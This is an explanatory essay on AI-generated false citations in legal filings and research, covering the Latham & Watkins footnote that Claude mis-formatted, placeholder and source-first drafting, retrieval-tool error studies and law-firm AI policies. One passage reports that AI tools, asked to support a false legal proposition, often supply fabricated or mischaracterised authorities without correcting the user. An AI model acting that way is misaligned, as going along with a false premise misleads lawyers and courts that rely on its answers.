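A link can mislead reviewers into trusting a false reference. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Walters and Wilder, in which 18% of fabricated references had a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones. False references are also harder to notice when the ones around them are correct. Sakai and colleagues found false references scattered among correct ones, and judged that spotting them by hand is nearly infeasible for readers outside their own specialty.

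Ansari's finding that every reference combined at least two faults deserves less weight than he gives it, because he assigned two labels to each one. He also classified the references by himself and had no comparison group of fakes that reviewers had caught. He did not observe any reviewers, so the three shortcuts are a plausible reconstruction. One of the published references names its author as "Firstname Lastname", which anyone who read it would have noticed, and some of the other 99 may also have survived because nobody read them.

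### The Latham & Watkins filing

A 2025 case shows what can happen when people do check sources. Concord and other music publishers were suing Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for copyright infringement, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude conversations Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, defended the company's proposed margin of error in a written declaration, with a footnote citing a statistics article in support.

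*Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025) is a sworn account of how the footnote went wrong. Another associate at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, had used Google to find a real article that supported Chen's point. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The article was "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. The footnote, reproduced in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), cited it as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel.

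According to Dukanovic, the firm's reviewers checked the citation by clicking the link, reading the article and confirming that it supported the declaration. They corrected the volume and page numbers but did not notice that the title and authors at the top of the article differed from those in the footnote. They also missed two smaller errors introduced during formatting, one in a title and one in a company's name. The publishers' lawyers noticed the false reference and raised it at a hearing.

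Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, in her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), called an error in a declaration's citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She considered it less grave than it had first appeared because she accepted that a person had found a real article. But she could not see how a manual check had missed that the title was completely different. She struck out the paragraph that relied on the article and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

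The only account of the check comes from the firm that made the mistake, and the judge's doubts are reasonable. If the account is accurate, though, the reviewers did the hardest part of the job, confirming that the article supported the sentence, but missed the easiest, comparing the names. The working link and supportive text may have convinced them that the citation was correct before they got that far. Automation bias would also make the error easier to miss, because nobody expects a formatting tool to change the title of a document it has just received. Even a person who chooses and reads the source before drafting can therefore end up with a false reference if an AI handles the citation afterwards.

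### Citations that nobody read

Long before chatbots, people cited works they hadn't read. *GhostCite* refers to an early-2000s estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting the original. Copying a citation also copies any mistakes in it.

Lawyers also repeat claims without checking the original source, and this can change how courts apply the law. *Untangling Unreliable Citations* (Alsbrook, 2024) traces one example to a Kansas judge's remark that the side questioning a company's representative under oath should describe its topics with "painstaking specificity." Other lawyers and judges repeated the phrase without going back to the rule, until it looked like an established standard. Courts then wrongly applied it against people suing corporations, and Kansas now has conflicting decisions on the point.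 Because the source was real, a search for invented cases would not have caught the error.

*GhostCite* reports a survey of researchers with 94 usable responses, in which 41.5% of respondents admitted copying BibTeX entries (ready-made reference records) without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference. Most respondents (91.5%) held authors mainly responsible for citations, which may be one reason why reviewers skip this check. The samples were small and self-selected, and people tend to under-report their own carelessness.

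Copying also makes a false reference more convincing, because a search for it turns up other papers that cite it. *GhostCite* found one erroneous reference in 16 papers.

### What a second reviewer adds

If a brief contains 40 citations and each has a 6.57% chance of being false, the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance of at least one false citation is about 93% (1 − 0.9343^40). If a reviewer catches 80% of false citations, each citation still has a 1.3% chance of being false and getting past the reviewer, and the chance that at least one does so is about 41%. The 80% figure is purely illustrative, because none of the experiments above measured a catch rate for legal citations.

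| Who checks the brief | False citations left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6 | 93% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 0.5 | 41% |
| Two reviewers who each catch 80%, independently | 0.1 | 10% |
| Two reviewers, where the second catches half of what the first missed | 0.3 | 23% |
| Two reviewers who miss the same items | 0.5 | 41% |

How much a second reviewer helps depends almost entirely on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. A single reviewer would have to catch about 98% of false citations to leave only a 5% chance that any remain.

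The calculation assumes that every citation has the same risk of error, that errors occur independently, that reviewers catch each kind of error equally well, and that they fix every error they catch without adding new ones. The second assumption is doubtful because one paper in Ansari's data had 13 of the 100 false references. If errors cluster like that in briefs, more briefs will be free of errors than the table implies, and a few will have many more errors. The 6.57% figure also excludes misquotations and misrepresented sources, which reviewers probably catch less often.

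Two reviewers in the same firm are likely to miss some of the same false sources, because both will find the same title plausible, click the same working link and recognise the same names. The overlap probably grows if the second reviewer sees the first one's tick beside a citation. Latham responded to its error with "multiple levels of additional review", which will help to the extent that the extra reviewers check different things. One could read each source without seeing the brief and summarise it, while another compares every name, title and number in the citation with the source's first page.

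### When a control shifts the bias

A control shifts the bias when it removes invented sources but leads the writer to accept real ones that do not support the claim. For example, a brief might cite three invented cases and misrepresent four real ones. The firm then requires every case to appear in a legal database. The writer deletes the three invented cases, keeps the sentences they supported and searches for real cases to cite instead, which is after-the-fact sourcing. If two of the three replacements do not fit, the brief now cites no invented cases but misrepresents six real ones, so the total number of faulty citations has fallen only from seven to six.

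People accepted the invented cases because of automation bias, and confirmation bias led them to accept the replacements too. A writer who already believes a sentence and needs a source for it can be tempted to accept a partial match. LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, gives an example of a close match. A student used AI to summarise a source and wrote that Caterpillar's driverless trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave the five-billion figure but did not mention those years. A checker who searched the page for "5 billion" would have found it and might well have stopped there.

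A check that removes fabricated citations but leaves the number of misrepresented sources unchanged is incomplete, but it has not led writers to replace one kind of error with the other. To find out whether a check is having that effect, a firm or journal could keep a list of the citations it rejected and have someone read the replacements.

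## Placeholder citations and drafting from a fixed set of sources

A writer can keep an AI system from inventing citations by telling it not to write any. The system drafts the text and leaves a placeholder citation, such as [CITATION NEEDED], wherever a source belongs, and the writer fills them in afterwards. In source-first drafting, the writer collects and reads the sources before drafting starts. Both methods give the system few chances to invent a source. But whether the writer finds the sources before or after drafting matters a great deal when they turn out not to support what the draft says.

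### The placeholder method, stage by stage

The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab teaches the placeholder method in *Brief Drafting*, a workshop guide for lawyers that divides the work into five stages. The lawyer begins with her own research, or at least her "own thinking about the issues". She then asks the AI for the legal standard on each point, what the other side must prove and which counterarguments to expect, and tells it not to cite any cases. In the second stage, the AI organizes this material into an outline with the legal question, the rule, its application to the facts and the result for each argument. In the third, it drafts one section at a time and writes [CITATION NEEDED] wherever a case should be cited.

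The lawyer does the fourth stage herself. For each marker, she finds a real case that supports the sentence, reads at least the relevant section, checks that no later court has overruled the case, and inserts the citation. She also checks the AI's statements of law and fact. Editing for style comes last. Vanderbilt's time budget assumes savings of 30% on drafting and an extra 20% for verification, but the guide gives no measurements to support these figures.

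FreeAcademy's *Drafting Motions and Briefs Without Hallucinations*, a lesson from an online course, uses the same marker but has the lawyer fill each one by querying an AI research tool connected to a case database. A program then checks the draft's citations, and a lawyer reads the whole draft before signing. The lesson's checklist also requires that no case come from having "asked the AI for cases on X", which is hard to reconcile with filling the markers with an AI tool.

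Both are non-binding teaching materials, and Vanderbilt tells lawyers that they need not follow the stages rigidly. A firm that wanted to require the method would need a way to check whether its lawyers had used it. Vanderbilt's advice to save the AI's draft separately would let a supervisor compare it with the finished brief to see which case replaced each marker and whether the sentence around it changed.

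Neither guide cites a test of placeholders, though FreeAcademy says its checklist "prevented countless sanctions in 2026". The argument for placeholders is that models tend to guess when a draft calls for a citation, and a marker gives them something else to write. The biomedical experiment by Topaz and colleagues offers some indirect support, because its prompt required a complete reference and the models often made one up.

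If the lawyer forgets to replace a placeholder, the judge sees a gap, which is embarrassing but deceives nobody. An overlooked fake citation could deceive the judge because it looks like any other citation. Models don't always follow instructions to use placeholders, so someone still has to search the draft for case names that shouldn't be there.

### TK and [CITATION NEEDED]

Journalists have long used a similar marker, TK, which stands for "to come" and is misspelled on purpose. A reporter might write that a bridge "opened in TK and carries TK cars a day". Few English words contain those two letters together, so searching for them before publication finds every gap with few false matches.

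In that sentence the facts are missing, and the reporter can't finish it without finding them. [CITATION NEEDED] usually comes after a finished sentence. The AI has already stated the rule, so the marker suggests that only the proof is missing, when the rule may be wrong. A lawyer could get closer to the older practice by telling the AI to leave the rule blank as well, so that the draft reads "a landlord must deliver the notice by [RULE AND SOURCE]".

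### One paragraph, written twice

Suppose that a landlord taped a notice to leave to a tenant's door and that she found it the same evening. Her lawyer asks an AI system to argue that the notice was invalid, with placeholders for the cases. It writes:

> A landlord must hand a notice to leave to the tenant in person [CITATION NEEDED]. A notice left at the door is void, even if the tenant finds it right away [CITATION NEEDED]. Here the landlord taped the notice to the door, so it is void.

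The lawyer could now look for a case to fit the second sentence. She searches a database for "notice", "door" and "void" and finds *Marsh v. Oldham* (an imaginary case), in which a landlord taped a notice to the door of a tenant he knew to be in hospital. The tenant came home after the deadline, and the court held the notice void. The lawyer reads the paragraph with the ruling and fills the gap:

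> A notice left at the door is void, however soon the tenant finds it. *Marsh v. Oldham*.

The case exists, the citation is correct, the tenant won and all three search words appear in the opinion. But the judge relied on the landlord's knowledge that the tenant was away, and two paragraphs later he wrote that he did not need to decide what happens when a tenant finds the notice in time. The brief misrepresents *Marsh* on the point that matters to the client.

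Or the lawyer could put the draft aside and ask how courts treat notices left at the door. She reads *Marsh* to the end, and she reads the statute, which requires landlords to "deliver" a notice without saying how. Then she writes her own paragraph:

> The statute requires a landlord to deliver a notice to leave but does not define delivery. In *Marsh v. Oldham*, the court held that a notice was void when the landlord had taped it to the door of a tenant he knew was in hospital. The court left open whether such a notice is valid if the tenant finds it in time. This court should hold that it is not.

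This is a weaker argument, because the lawyer has to persuade the judge to go beyond *Marsh*. She may decide to drop the point. This makes the first version tempting, especially the night before a deadline, and both versions would pass a database lookup.

If a sentence misstates the law, no current case supports it, so the lawyer can only change it, delete it or cite a case that doesn't fit. A lawyer who fills every marker without changing the text will therefore give each false sentence a bad citation. Vanderbilt's instructions for this step tell the lawyer to find a supporting case and confirm that it "says what you need it to say", but don't mention changing the sentence. That almost invites confirmation bias. The separate check on the AI's statements of law might still catch the error, but it would be safer to add an instruction to change or delete any sentence without a supporting case.

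Outdated rules are harder to catch because plenty of real decisions support them. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a law-school exam in which OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. A lawyer could easily fill a placeholder for that rule with a real case that supports the draft, and only the check for later rulings would reveal that the rule no longer holds.

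In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), a case before an Oregon court, lawyers deleted citations to fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law in place. According to Vaquill, the court found that this did not correct the filing and called it a coverup.

### Asking an AI to find the support

The lawyer in the example did her own search. Others have an AI system do the search too, and often tell it what the answer should be. In *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, Johnston quotes a prompt that a lawyer at the American firm Morgan & Morgan gave to an internal AI tool during a lawsuit over an exploding hoverboard. The lawyer asked for a paragraph arguing that the court must exclude evidence about a discarded cigarette, with "case law from federal court in Wyoming to support exclusion". The lawyers later faced sanctions because the filing contained hallucinated cases.

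With better tools, the same habit can lead to a different error. In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Glenn Ellis used an AI legal research tool to find authorities for propositions of law, then put them into his brief with the tool's descriptions or excerpts. All nine citations were wrong. Four cited real cases that did not support what the brief said, four more included fabricated quotations, and one cited a case that did not exist, which was the only error that looking up the case names would have caught.

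Ellis admitted that he had not double-checked the citations. He thought either he or the tool had mistakenly put quotation marks around descriptions of the cases. The judge's order does not name the tool, but Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* reports that Ellis had told a colleague he used Grammarly and a cite-checking tool from Lexis.

LLRX's review suggests that the wording of the request is part of the problem. When users ask for support for a false legal proposition, AI tools often supply fabricated or mischaracterised authorities instead of correcting the mistake. LLRX advises lawyers to phrase questions neutrally. In the tenancy example, a lawyer would ask how courts treat notices left at the door, rather than ask for cases that hold them void.

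### Starting from the sources

In source-first drafting, the writer chooses the sources, reads them and notes what each one establishes and on which page. The AI then drafts only from those notes or documents, with a pointer to the source after every claim. The writer can check the draft against her notes, which she made before the draft could influence her reading. She could still collect only sources that favour her side, so a lawyer also has to look for contrary cases.

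A fixed set of sources does not stop the model from adding material that isn't in them. LLRX cites 2024 tests in which AI tools read contracts with missing information, such as a blacked-out limit on liability, and made up answers instead of reporting the gaps. A draft from fixed sources therefore still needs a citation check, but the check is much quicker because the checker already has every document and has read it.

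Retrieval tools automate part of this. Researchers at Facebook described the technique, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. The tool searches a collection, such as a database of court decisions, for passages close in meaning to the question. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them. The citations come mostly from the collection rather than the model's memory. But the search may return a case from the wrong state, and the model may misread a passage or fill a gap from memory. Unlike a writer who works source-first, the user may not have read any of the cases.

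The collection itself can contain fake cases. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, he attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, both added its full text and linked its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Both removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss such citations.

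### How often retrieval tools go wrong

In the best-known test of legal retrieval tools, from May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) found hallucinations in 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI, 33% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% from GPT-4, a general-purpose model. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so the percentages don't measure how often the tools invented cases.

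Lawyers still quote these figures, which describe products that are two and a half years old. The company Vals AI tested newer versions of these tools in July 2025. LLRX reports that the legal tools answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for human lawyers. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions covering many states. But Vals measured whether the answers were right, and a right answer can still cite the wrong case. The two sets of figures therefore don't show how much the tools' citations have improved.

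The later evidence on citations comes mostly from court orders. Several involve CoCounsel, an AI research and drafting tool on Westlaw. In July 2025 Katherine Cervantes, a junior lawyer in California, used it for the first time to help draft a letter to the court in *Hill v. Workday*. She left checking the citations to a paralegal, who missed one. The letter cited a non-existent decision, *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi*, and misrepresented the holdings of a real one.

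Cervantes said she had meant to cite a Kentucky decision with the same party names and suggested that Westlaw's copying function had failed. Judge Peter Kang considered that highly improbable, because the docket number, database number, court and date were all wrong. In *Hill v. Workday* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he called the result a "Frankensteinian legal citation" with the hallmarks of an AI hallucination, but did not decide whether CoCounsel had produced it. In a second *Hill v. Workday* order (2026), he sanctioned her supervisor, Lenden Webb, and wrote that the use of AI was part of the cause. Webb had read the product's disclaimer about accuracy, but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" it could hallucinate.

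In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief in *United States v. Farris*. The lawyer had apparently used CoCounsel after August 2025, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), so the product was much newer than the ones Magesh and colleagues tested. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers" (quoted in Vaquill).

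The evidence against Lexis products is thinner. A lawyer in *Integrity Investment Fund v. Raoul* told an Illinois court that his team had used Lexis and one of its document-analysis products, but nothing like ChatGPT. Nobody could find one of the cases cited in their complaint. Matuszak's *AI Hallucination* reproduces the court's summary, which calls the error inexplicable. Only the lawyer's account identifies the tools his team used, and lawyers in trouble have an obvious reason to name a reputable product.

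Vaquill's count of Charlotin's database suggests that these cases are not isolated. Of the 117 American entries that involve lawyers and name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Like the database's other counts, these are not error rates, so we can't use them to tell which kind of tool is safer.

### A trial with law students

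*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, provides the most direct evidence on how retrieval affects people's finished work. In late 2024, 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan completed six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with no AI. One tool, Vincent AI, retrieves material from a legal database. The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, reasons at length before answering but had no retrieval.

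Schwarcz and colleagues found 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, 4 in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Johnston says some of the o1-preview cases were "entirely fabricated". vLex, the company that makes Vincent AI, gives the figure for students without AI in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), under a headline about "even fewer" hallucinations than humans.

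A difference of one doesn't support that headline. Even the gap between the two AI tools is less certain than it looks. If both tools had the same underlying hallucination rate, and students completed the same number of assignments with each, chance alone would split 14 hallucinations at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. The same calculation for o1-preview against no AI gives about 12%. Both calculations treat each hallucination as independent, although a student who trusts one invented case may well trust the next. The results are consistent with retrieval reducing invented sources, but they don't show how large the effect is.

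Students also had a reason to prefer the riskier tool, o1-preview. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that it improved the quality of legal analysis in three of the six tasks and raised overall quality more than Vincent AI did. In FreeAcademy's version of the placeholder method, a general model writes the argument and a retrieval tool supplies the cases, which is meant to combine the benefits of both. Schwarcz and colleagues expected combining the two technologies to help, but they did not test a combination or require any group to use placeholders.

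The evidence that either tool made students more accurate was only mixed, except for o1-preview on a task that required students to focus on a single document, a complaint the researchers had given them. That task was the closest the trial came to source-first drafting, and the result suggests that a strong model is more useful for analysing a source the writer already has than for finding one.

Schwarcz has since run another trial with three Minnesota colleagues and about 100 students, posted in April 2026 according to Midwest Frontier AI. The students used AI to synthesise legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it. This eases the worry that writers learn less from sources they read with AI's help, but it doesn't show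 whether they cite those sources more accurately.

### After the sources are in

An AI system that edits a draft can add false citations even if the writer has found, read and correctly cited every source. Riley's *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (2026) covers a lawsuit against Amazon in which the consumers' lawyers used AI to "harmonize" drafts of a brief. They told the judge that the tool had introduced a fake citation, which the associate assigned to check the citations missed. In Law360's *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations* (2026), another lawyer said false citations had appeared in a later draft after he used an AI program to check the citations.

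Both explanations come from lawyers facing a judge's questions, but they describe a real weakness in the placeholder method, which controls the AI only during the first draft. Vanderbilt's guide even has the AI format the citations, the step at which Claude replaced an article's title and authors in the Latham & Watkins filing. A writer could guard against this by saving a list of citations as she inserts them and checking the final document against that list.

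### Banning AI drafting

Some institutions avoid these complications by forbidding AI drafting, as The New York Times does for freelancers. Judge Sharon Coleman, a federal judge in Illinois, prohibits lawyers from using AI to "draft memoranda". Walter objects in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) that the word "draft" is unclear, and that a lawyer who writes a memorandum by hand could still cite fake cases from AI research.

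If Walter reads Coleman's rule correctly, it restricts the wrong step. It stops AI from writing sentences but may still let it supply authorities. The placeholder method lets AI write the sentences and prevents it from supplying the authorities. Ellis used AI much as the rule may allow in *Smith v. Athena*, to find support for his propositions. A ban on AI drafting does have one advantage over placeholders, because a lawyer who has to write each statement of law herself is less likely to adopt a model's fluent exaggeration. But a judge can't easily tell whether the lawyer or the model wrote a paragraph.

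Judge Kang's standing order allows AI but requires lawyers to understand the limits of their tools and to keep records, such as their prompts, that can show compliance. From the prompts, a judge could see whether a lawyer had asked for placeholders or for cases to support a conclusion.

Walter proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite, and that the court's electronic filing system reject any document with a citation that has no matching copy. Lawyers would at least have to obtain each case, but they could still download it without reading it, and the system would accept a real case that the document misrepresents. To catch hallucinated cases, the system would also have to compare each copy with an official one. Walter argues that a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text to file, but the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed texts that ChatGPT had generated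 for their fake cases.

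## Mandatory citation checks in law firms

Unless courts adopt something like Walter's proposal, law firms are mainly responsible for catching false citations before filing. Several large American firms have had written rules on AI since 2023, usually requiring lawyers to verify whatever an AI tool produces. Four firms have had to explain their rules to a judge after filing false citations. Their explanations show who was supposed to check what, at which stage, and whether anything would have kept an unchecked brief from being filed. Like Charlotin's database, they leave out the firms that caught the error by following their rules.

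### Gordon Rees

Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, which has more than 1,600 lawyers, adopted its first AI policy on 28 June 2023. Lawyers needed the IT department's approval to use an AI program, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) from the US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama. Nobody could use AI-prepared material outside the firm without "prior verification of the accuracy of the same by the user", so the person who used the AI also checked its output.

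The policy failed in the bankruptcy of Jackson Hospital & Clinic. Cassie Preston, a lawyer in the firm's Atlanta office, represented a company that had provided services during heart surgery and wanted the hospital to pay its bills. She had little experience in bankruptcy law and did not consult the firm's bankruptcy group. After Judge Christopher Hawkins rejected the company's claim, she filed a motion on 29 July 2025 asking him to reconsider. The motion cited cases that did not exist, attributed invented quotations to real cases and cited others for points that do not appear in them. Judge Hawkins had already questioned her use of sources at two hearings, so he checked the citations himself. Lawyers for the hospital and one of its lenders also found the errors and reported them to the court on 21 August.

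Five days later, less than ninety minutes before the hearing, Preston filed two more documents with further errors, including one of the same invented quotations, now attributed to a different case. At the hearing she told the judge that nobody had used generative AI for the motion. She later admitted that this was untrue and that she had known someone had used it. She said that she normally checked authorities in Westlaw but had not done so this time.

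In its response to the court, Gordon Rees (2025) said that its management learned of the problem only after the judge ordered the firm on 28 August to explain itself. By then the accusation had been in the court record for a week, and the only Gordon Rees lawyer known to have dealt with it was the one accused. A rule that such accusations go straight to the firm's general counsel would have taken very little effort and might have prevented the second round of errors.

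The firm had updated its AI policy on 30 July, one day after the false motion, without knowing about the case. The new version linked to a list of permitted and forbidden tools and extended the verification duty to anyone acting on the user's behalf. It was in force when Preston filed her August documents. When Judge Hawkins asked about it, the firm said it had no specific record that Preston had acknowledged either version.

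Gordon Rees then paid the full $55,721.20 its opponents had claimed in legal fees, with $35,227.20 going to the lender and $20,494.00 to the hospital. Its IT department listed about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared, and a partner picked out the court filings and checked their citations. The firm identified one other affected case, in Georgia.

On 19 September the firm adopted a separate policy on citation checks. Lawyers must now check every brief in full before filing, to confirm that the cases are still good law and that the citations "reflect what the cases actually say". This rule is much better than the one from 2023 because it covers misrepresented sources as well as invented ones, and applies even if nobody admits to using AI. The firm calls the duty non-delegable, but a lawyer can meet it by confirming that another lawyer on the case has done the check. Neither the firm nor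 the court mentions any record of which sources that colleague opened, so an email saying the check was done would seem to be enough.

The little evidence on whether the new policy works comes from opponents and critics. In December 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Pol* warned a Gordon Rees lawyer not to file fictitious citations, and noted that other citations did not support the text beside them. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* treats the warning as a sign that the September policy had failed. However, it gives the date of the order but not of the brief, which may predate the policy.

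The accusation in *Huynh v. Redis Labs*, a California lawsuit, concerns a later filing. In February 2026 the plaintiff's lawyers alleged that a Gordon Rees brief misstated several decisions about when a court may end a case to punish a party for withholding evidence. They wrote that the brief cited *Doppes v. Bentley Motors* against such a penalty, although the appeal court in *Doppes* had ordered the penalty and criticised the trial judge for refusing it. They also listed quotations that they could not find in the cited opinions, and said the partner responsible was the one in *Villalovos-Gutierrez*. It is unclear whether the court ever ruled on the accusation, and Above the Law cautions that any errors need not have come from AI. If the accusation is true, a search for the case names would miss these errors, which are of a kind the September policy expressly tells lawyers to look for.

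### Three other firms

Butler Snow, a firm with over 400 lawyers, had a stricter rule. From June 2023, its lawyers needed written permission from the head of their practice group to use a chatbot for research, and then had to check the results in full by traditional methods. Judge Anna Manasco's *Sanctions Order* in *Johnson v. Dunn* (US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) describes how the rule failed.

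In May 2025 William Cranford drafted two motions for the former head of Alabama's prisons, whom a prisoner was suing. His supervisor Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without asking permission or looking them up. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors in the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not typically check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who headed the practice group, approved one motion within about fifteen minutes of receiving it and had not read the other. The prisoner's lawyers found that five citations were false.

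Lunsford explained that his group expected whoever added an authority to have verified it. He could not recall another time in more than ten years when Reeves had failed to do so. Most of the citations the two partners added came from earlier briefs, where somebody had presumably read the case already. The custom was therefore fairly safe until Reeves began taking citations from elsewhere, which Cranford had no way of knowing. The written rule did not expose the change, since Lunsford had never received a request for permission to use ChatGPT. Practice group leaders like him did not need permission.

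Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known Wall Street firm, must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks who has finished. The training teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires an independent check of every citation an AI program produces. On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion with false citations in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the false citations. In a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) said that its lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that its ordinary citation review had also missed the errors.

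Insurance Journal (2026) calls this ordinary review a "secondary review process". The letter does not say who did the review or whether they opened the sources, so the reviewer may have read only the brief. Anyone who checked only that the cases exist would have passed most of them. The letter lists corrections to 42 paragraphs, 21 of them in the motion. Most of the corrections to the motion keep the case and change a page number, a description or a quotation. One gives a new volume, page and year for *In re Soundview Elite* and rewrites the words quoted from it.

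The firm does not believe that AI caused the errors in its other filings. One of these errors was a wrong subtitle for an Amnesty International report. It resembles the mistake that Claude introduced into the Latham & Watkins footnote, but people also get titles wrong.

Goldberg Segalla changed its rule just before it submitted a filing with a fake citation. The firm, with about 440 lawyers, was defending the Chicago Housing Authority against families whose children had suffered brain damage from lead paint. After a jury awarded the families $24 million, the firm filed a motion challenging the verdict on 17 March 2025. On the main dispute about evidence, the motion relied on *Mack v. Anderson*, an Illinois Supreme Court decision that does not exist.

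According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Order* (2025), from July 2023 the firm's lawyers needed approval from its IT department and leadership before using AI. On 12 March 2025, five days before the filing, the firm replaced this rule with a duty on the user to review the output "meticulously". Danielle Malaty, the partner who used ChatGPT, followed neither rule, and the problem began before the change. She said that she had begun using ChatGPT on the case on 6 January, and another invented decision appeared in a motion filed on 6 February, both while the older rule was in force.

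Malaty said she had expected other partners to review her work before anyone filed it. Larry Mason, the lead lawyer, signed the motion after reading it for typing errors and factual accuracy, and said nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases. He also said he had no reason to suspect an invented case because the firm prohibited AI. According to the firm's dates, however, the prohibition had ended before he signed. Completed documents went to his assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

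The families' lawyers reported in May that they could not find *Mack*. The firm apologised and said it had carried out an "exhaustive investigation". In July Mason told Judge Thomas Cushing three times that only one citation was false. The families' lawyers then identified fourteen places where the same motion cited a case for something it did not decide. In one, the motion said that a court had upheld a cut in damages, when that court had refused to reduce a $12 million award. Goldberg Segalla attributed only the two invented cases to AI and did not explain the other errors. Someone who had tried to read each cited case would have found both kinds of error.

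| Firm | Rule on AI when it filed the false citations | Who had to check | What could have stopped an unchecked filing | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Rees | Approved tools only, with verification before release | The person who used the AI | Nothing on record | Opposing lawyers and the judge |
| Butler Snow | Written permission, then full checks | The person who used the AI | Nothing on record | Opposing lawyers |
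| Sullivan & Cromwell | Training before access, then an independent check | The lawyer using the AI, then a general citation review | The citation review, which missed the errors | Opposing lawyers |
| Goldberg Segalla | Prior approval until 12 March 2025, then review of the output | The person who used the AI | Nothing on record | Opposing lawyers |

All four firms controlled access to AI more tightly than they controlled court filings. Sullivan & Cromwell could prove that a lawyer had finished training before opening an AI tool, but its letter mentions no proof that anyone had checked the motion before filing. A lawyer who ignores a rule on AI use is also the least likely to tell colleagues that a draft needs extra checking. A rule that covers every brief, as Gordon Rees's now does, avoids that problem.

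### Why judges spared two of the firms

Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but released Butler Snow without sanction. She found that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", a finding Gordon Rees later quoted in its own defence. Four months later, Judge Hawkins reached a similar conclusion about Gordon Rees. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* reproduces his reasons. The firm had adopted its AI policies, paid its opponents' fees, investigated Preston's other filings, supervised her remaining cases, introduced the citation policy and trained its lawyers.

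These rulings seem to reward firms for having rules on paper. Of Gordon Rees's measures, only the two AI policies predated the court's order, and the second came a day after the first false motion. Lunsford could not recall any requests under Butler Snow's permission rule. A firm's managers could reasonably conclude that a policy, a training session and a prompt apology offer decent protection, while a system that delays filings until somebody has checked them costs money every week.

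A firm's policy can also lead to harsher sanctions for its lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that Judge Manasco cited Butler Snow's repeated warnings and controls as a reason the three lawyers deserved more than a fine and a reprimand. That is fair to Reeves, who knew the rule and broke it. But the firm decides how drafts move between its lawyers, and it could have required someone to check a partner's additions.

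The best reply to the objection is that the judges were not assessing whether the policies worked. The false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* were in motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 does not apply to those. Judge Manasco relied instead on the court's inherent authority, its general power to discipline the people who appear before it. Artigliere (2025), in *When AI Policies Fail*, explains that discipline under this authority requires conduct "tantamount to bad faith", which is more than negligence or even recklessness. A firm that had warned its lawyers about invented cases since 2023 plainly did not want them to file any, and its policy was good evidence of that regardless of how well it worked.

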